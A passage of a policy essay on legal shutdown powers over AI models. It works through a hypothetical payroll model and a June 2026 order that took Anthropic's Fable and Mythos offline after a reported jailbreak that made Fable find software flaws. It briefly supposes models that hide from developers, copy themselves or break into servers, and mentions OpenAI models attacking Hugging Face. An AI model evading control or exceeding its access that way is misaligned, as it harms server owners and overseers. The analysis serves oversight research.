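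These invented results would be much more useful to officials than a certificate that Northfield "has a shutdown capability". Northfield could fix the contact list that week. The three silent customers are a harder problem, and their silence might justify ending their licences.

The auditor should also compare the inventory with billing records and chip use, since a copy missing from the inventory would never receive the order. To avoid harming anyone, Northfield could run most drills on a duplicate service, then stop the real one for a few minutes at a quiet hour after hospitals had tested their backups. Testing only the duplicate would provide weaker evidence, because it might lack the forgotten connections that make a real shutdown fail.

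### When the developer is known and obeys

Supporters of a shutdown power can accept all these limits and still want one. Most use of the leading closed models goes through computers that the developer or a large cloud company controls. Those companies have offices, bank accounts and customers to lose, so they will usually obey a lawful order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* warns that a capability may already be "out in the wild" when a government acts. But officials' inability to reach some copies is a poor reason to leave thousands of others running.

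The earlier calculation for Northfield supports this. With a 50 per cent chance that the fault is real, stopping the model cuts the expected cost from $2.5 billion to $850 million, even if lost copies leave a tenth of the danger in place. Restricting the model would cost slightly less, but either choice is far better than doing nothing.

The reply is weaker for the most dangerous systems. A model that can hide from its developer, or copy itself to new machines, is both more likely to cause a disaster and less likely to stop when ordered to. Officials can't fix that during the emergency, but they can reduce the risk beforehand by controlling where copies go. For instance, they could let Northfield license private copies only to customers who agree to take part in drills.

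## Who may give the order, and what limits it

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline. This was technically easy because Anthropic ran the models itself and obeyed. It was unclear whether one cabinet member should be able to order such a shutdown by letter, and who could have overruled the decision.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was available to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on X the next day to have defeated Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had also found a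 way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence, "until further notice", to give any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick cited export laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

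The ban on access covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The order did not stop training, or use by the company's American staff.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it would obey the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak", a trick that gets past a few of a model's safeguards, did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out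 in statute.

AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that the order drew a wave of criticism within two days. Allied governments complained because the sudden loss of access weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An opinion piece in CyberScoop later warned that an American kill-switch law would reinforce European fears that Washington could shut off American technology at will.

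On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos stayed limited to approved American organisations.

### What officials and the company learned

Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company found that many weaker models could also identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of Mythos's special abilities. It also says CAISI, the government's testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

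Anthropic had a strong incentive to understate the danger. But anyone who has Amazon's report can easily check its claim about weaker models, and publishing a false claim would have been foolish while it was asking the government to lift the order. It is harder to judge what else officials knew. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would reach Mythos through the exploit, but warns that this rests on anonymous sources. If officials had good evidence of that, the order looks far more reasonable than it does in Anthropic's account.

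In return for Lutnick lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to keep searching for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and computing power for testing them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the restored product slightly less useful to customers.

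None of these conditions obviously required keeping Fable offline for 18 days. Officials could have ordered a stop of two or three days, run Amazon's prompts on older models, and then let Fable return with extra monitoring while Anthropic built the filter. They may have had grounds to wait longer if they feared something worse than the flaws in Amazon's report, but outsiders can't tell.

The withdrawal interrupted service for companies that had built Fable into their products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that called the model, including tools that switched to the newest version automatically. They could move to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but might first have to check customer contracts and data rules. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended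 on it. Stopping a model that hospitals had used for a year could be much more disruptive.

The case shows that a government can get a model withdrawn worldwide within hours if the developer hosts it and obeys. But Anthropic had strong reasons to obey. It relied on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A company with less to lose might have kept its model running and gone to court.

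### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never used one so broadly.

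The letter rested on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public evidence gave some support to the worry about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do. But Lutnick's order also covered Canadians, and the law firm knows of no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds.

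The department also had to treat a customer's use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. The department could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on thousands of these answers. The essay considers this argument weak because the export rules let companies show foreign nationals in the United States the compiled version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

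Congress has been considering a bill that would let the department control remote access. Mayer Brown takes this to suggest that legislators think the department lacks that power now. That is plausible, but legislators also write bills to settle doubts about whether a power already exists.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, asks for the technical evidence, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. It also asks what would end the restriction and who would decide. A well-drafted shutdown law would have settled these matters in advance. Two of the members, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced bills five weeks later that would give officials emergency powers over AI, so a legislator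 can evidently object to the June order and still support such powers.

They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies as the statute describes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no such consultation had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The fear of political misuse

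In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security reports that when the export order arrived four months later, some observers suspected officials had singled Anthropic out. Bove, citing Politico, adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

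The evidence for retaliation is weak. Amazon's report was real, and Amazon is a major business partner of Anthropic with no obvious wish to hurt it. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, which suggests a general worry about hacking. But the government only made a request of OpenAI, while it gave Anthropic an order with criminal penalties. If Anthropic had first refused a request, as Politico's account implies, that might explain the difference without any grudge.

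An order that gives no reasons would read the same whether the official who sent it was honest or vindictive. Officials could also abuse the power without issuing an order, because a company that knows an order could remove its main product may agree to things that no law requires, such as changing how its model answers questions about the president. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use regulatory threats to make businesses suppress or punish speech. But a company would have to prove that an official had done this, and it might rather stay on good terms with its regulator than sue.

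### The free-speech argument

Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that lawmakers have moved quickly to restrain frontier companies, while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression.

The argument is strongest if what a model writes counts as speech, or as information that its users have a right to receive. Shutting down the model would then resemble closing a newspaper because of what it might print, which American courts almost never allow. The courts have not settled whether the comparison holds. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

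How easily officials could defend an order to stop a model against a charge of censorship would depend largely on their reason for it. When Northfield's payroll model enters a supplier's server, they could defend the order without mentioning anything the model had said, because enforcing a law against break-ins isn't censorship, even when the intruder is a language model. The June order is a harder case because the government was worried that Fable would tell people where software was weak and how to attack it. An order against a model because of its political answers would be, and should be, the hardest to defend.

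If the courts treat output as speech, they may also require a stricter procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that to ban a film, the censor must go to court promptly and prove the case there, rather than leave the cinema to sue. A shutdown law that leaves the company to start the appeal might therefore be valid for a model that breaks into servers but not for one that gives dangerous advice. Legislators could avoid this uncertainty by requiring the government to go to court for every shutdown.

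### The fear that courts are too slow

Supporters of a shutdown power worry that the harm will be done before a judge can rule. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for five days in July. A company with good lawyers could spend that long arguing about which documents the court may see, and some of the evidence may be secret.

A temporary restraining order would avoid most of that delay, but an official would have to explain a new kind of danger clearly to a judge at short notice, possibly at night.

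Slow courts also hurt the company. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave the department. The government lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong case does little for customers if the product comes back before a judge can rule. People who worry about hasty officials therefore have as much reason to want a fast hearing as people who worry about a rogue model.

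### Act first, hold the hearing soon after

American law usually deals with this problem by letting officials act at once and giving the owner a prompt hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry from a cold store before any hearing, because the food could make people ill in the meantime.

The closest precedent for a shutdown order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law required mine inspectors to stop an operation immediately if it put the public in imminent danger or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. Mining companies argued that they should get a hearing first. The Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because Congress had defined the danger quite precisely. For serious injury, the test was whether a rational person would refuse exposure to the hazard during the time needed to fix it.

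The law also let mine owners object quickly. An owner could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. A stop order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine, and the owner could then go to court. Officials later overturned some of the inspectors' orders. The Court took this as a sign that the reviews worked, since any emergency power will sometimes produce mistakes.

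By that standard, the June order was badly designed. Lutnick set no hearing date or end date, and there was no published definition of the danger for Anthropic to respond to. A court might still have upheld the order, because judges usually defer to the government on national security.

Another rule, 5 U.S.C. 558(c), covers licences that federal agencies issue. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must normally tell the holder in writing what is wrong and give it a chance to comply. The agency can skip this if the violation was wilful or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The rule would matter a lot if Congress required developers to get a licence for frontier models. It did not help Anthropic, which had needed no licence until the letter arrived. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from this section and from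 the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a company can argue only that the department violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. These exemptions make export law attractive to officials who want to act quickly, which is a good reason to give them a different power.

Under California's proposal, a company would have to obey first and go to court afterwards, which broadly fits the *Hodel* pattern. The state would be bound by the same constitutional requirement of due process, though not by section 558(c), which applies only to federal agencies. California's plan is fairer than the mining law in one way, because the company would get the first chance to contain its own system and would know in advance what its shutdown plan required.

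Refusal is a poor substitute for a definition of danger, though. If Politico is right that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable, a Californian official in Lutnick's place could have said that the company had refused to contain its system, and one disputed report would have been enough to meet the trigger. A statute based on the proposal would need a test of imminent and serious harm. It would also need a deadline for the hearing and an expiry date for the order, since a lawsuit can take months to resolve.

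### A minister, an agency, a court or a state

There are four main candidates to give a shutdown order.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Minister or cabinet secretary | Can act within hours and see secret intelligence | May punish a critic or spare an ally |
| Independent agency | Can build up expertise and keep it when governments change | May grow too close to the companies it supervises |
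| Court | Has no stake in the company or the election | Depends on others to find the danger and explain it |
| State government | Can act when the national government will not | May stop a model for people who never elected it |

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a minister, the Secretary of Homeland Security, give the order, but would require the Secretary to consult two other officials. Consultation helps if those officials know something the Secretary doesn't, but it is weak protection against political misuse because the same president can dismiss all three.

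An independent agency, whose leaders serve fixed terms, could give the order instead, but in the United States that independence is fragile. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, although Congress had tried to prevent it. Independence from politicians also doesn't guarantee independence from industry, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general complained after Davis-Besse.

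A judge is well placed to decide whether an official's order should continue, though few people want judges to monitor AI systems. American surveillance law already divides the work this way. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court's judges regularly handle secret evidence. A similar panel for AI could include technical advisers, so that the government would not have to explain basic concepts such as model weights in every case.

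A state may lack the authority to stop a model outside its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of those farmers live elsewhere. A California order to stop every running copy of a model would go further, because it would also govern service from a company's servers in Virginia to a customer in Ohio. A company could reasonably argue that California has no such authority. The state could limit its order to computers and customers in California, but a model that was breaking into servers would continue to do so from other states. State power is more useful as a backup when federal officials have seen the evidence and done nothing.

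Other countries may have little choice. In June, a decision in Washington removed the models from British users, whether or not the British government agreed. Requiring American officials to warn allied governments before a worldwide stop, or at least at the same time, would be a small burden and might ease some of the European mistrust.

The best arrangement for the United States is probably to let a named official order a short stop and require a court to approve a longer one. The official could then act quickly in the first few days, when speed matters most, but the court would take over the decision before the official could use the threat of a long closure as leverage.

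### Safeguards both sides could accept

People who want a fast order and people who fear one disagree more about who should hold the power than about safeguards. Four safeguards would barely affect the response in the first hours of an emergency.

| Safeguard | What supporters of a fast order would want | What critics would gain | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A short first version, with secret evidence shown only to a judge | A claim they can test | Lutnick cited laws but gave no reasons |
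| Expiry date | The ability to renew on fresh evidence | An order that ends if officials do nothing | The order applied "until further notice" |
| Appeal | The order stays in force during the appeal | A hearing within days, outside the department | No hearing was scheduled, and a customer sued |
| Published account | Time to repair the fault, and the right to withhold details of attacks | A record to compare with the next order | Anthropic published its version, and Bloomberg published the letter |

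Suppose the Secretary orders Northfield to stop all running copies of its payroll model on a Tuesday evening. Northfield obeys that night, receives two pages of reasons on Wednesday and puts its case to a judge on Friday. The order lapses the following Tuesday unless the judge extends it, and the Secretary publishes an account of it within 60 days. If the model is worth $20 million a day, a mistaken order that lapses after a week would cost about $140 million, compared with $360 million for a stop as long as Fable's.

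Requiring written reasons would probably improve the decision as well as the appeal. An official who has to write down why Fable is more dangerous than Opus 4.8 will ask somebody to test Opus 4.8. Publishing the reasons would also improve decisions in later cases. After Davis-Besse, the argument remained unsettled because the record of officials' reasons was missing, and the public has even less information about Fable.

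The two sides would still disagree about who bears the burden of proof when the week ends. Critics would want the government to show that the danger continues, as the censor had to in *Freedman*. Supporters would answer that Northfield should have to show that the model is safe, because it understands the model far better than any official does. A sensible rule would put the burden on the government if the company has handed over its logs and let officials test the model, and on the company if it has not. Northfield could then get its model back online sooner by cooperating, and officials could not keep it offline merely because they had run out of time to examine it.
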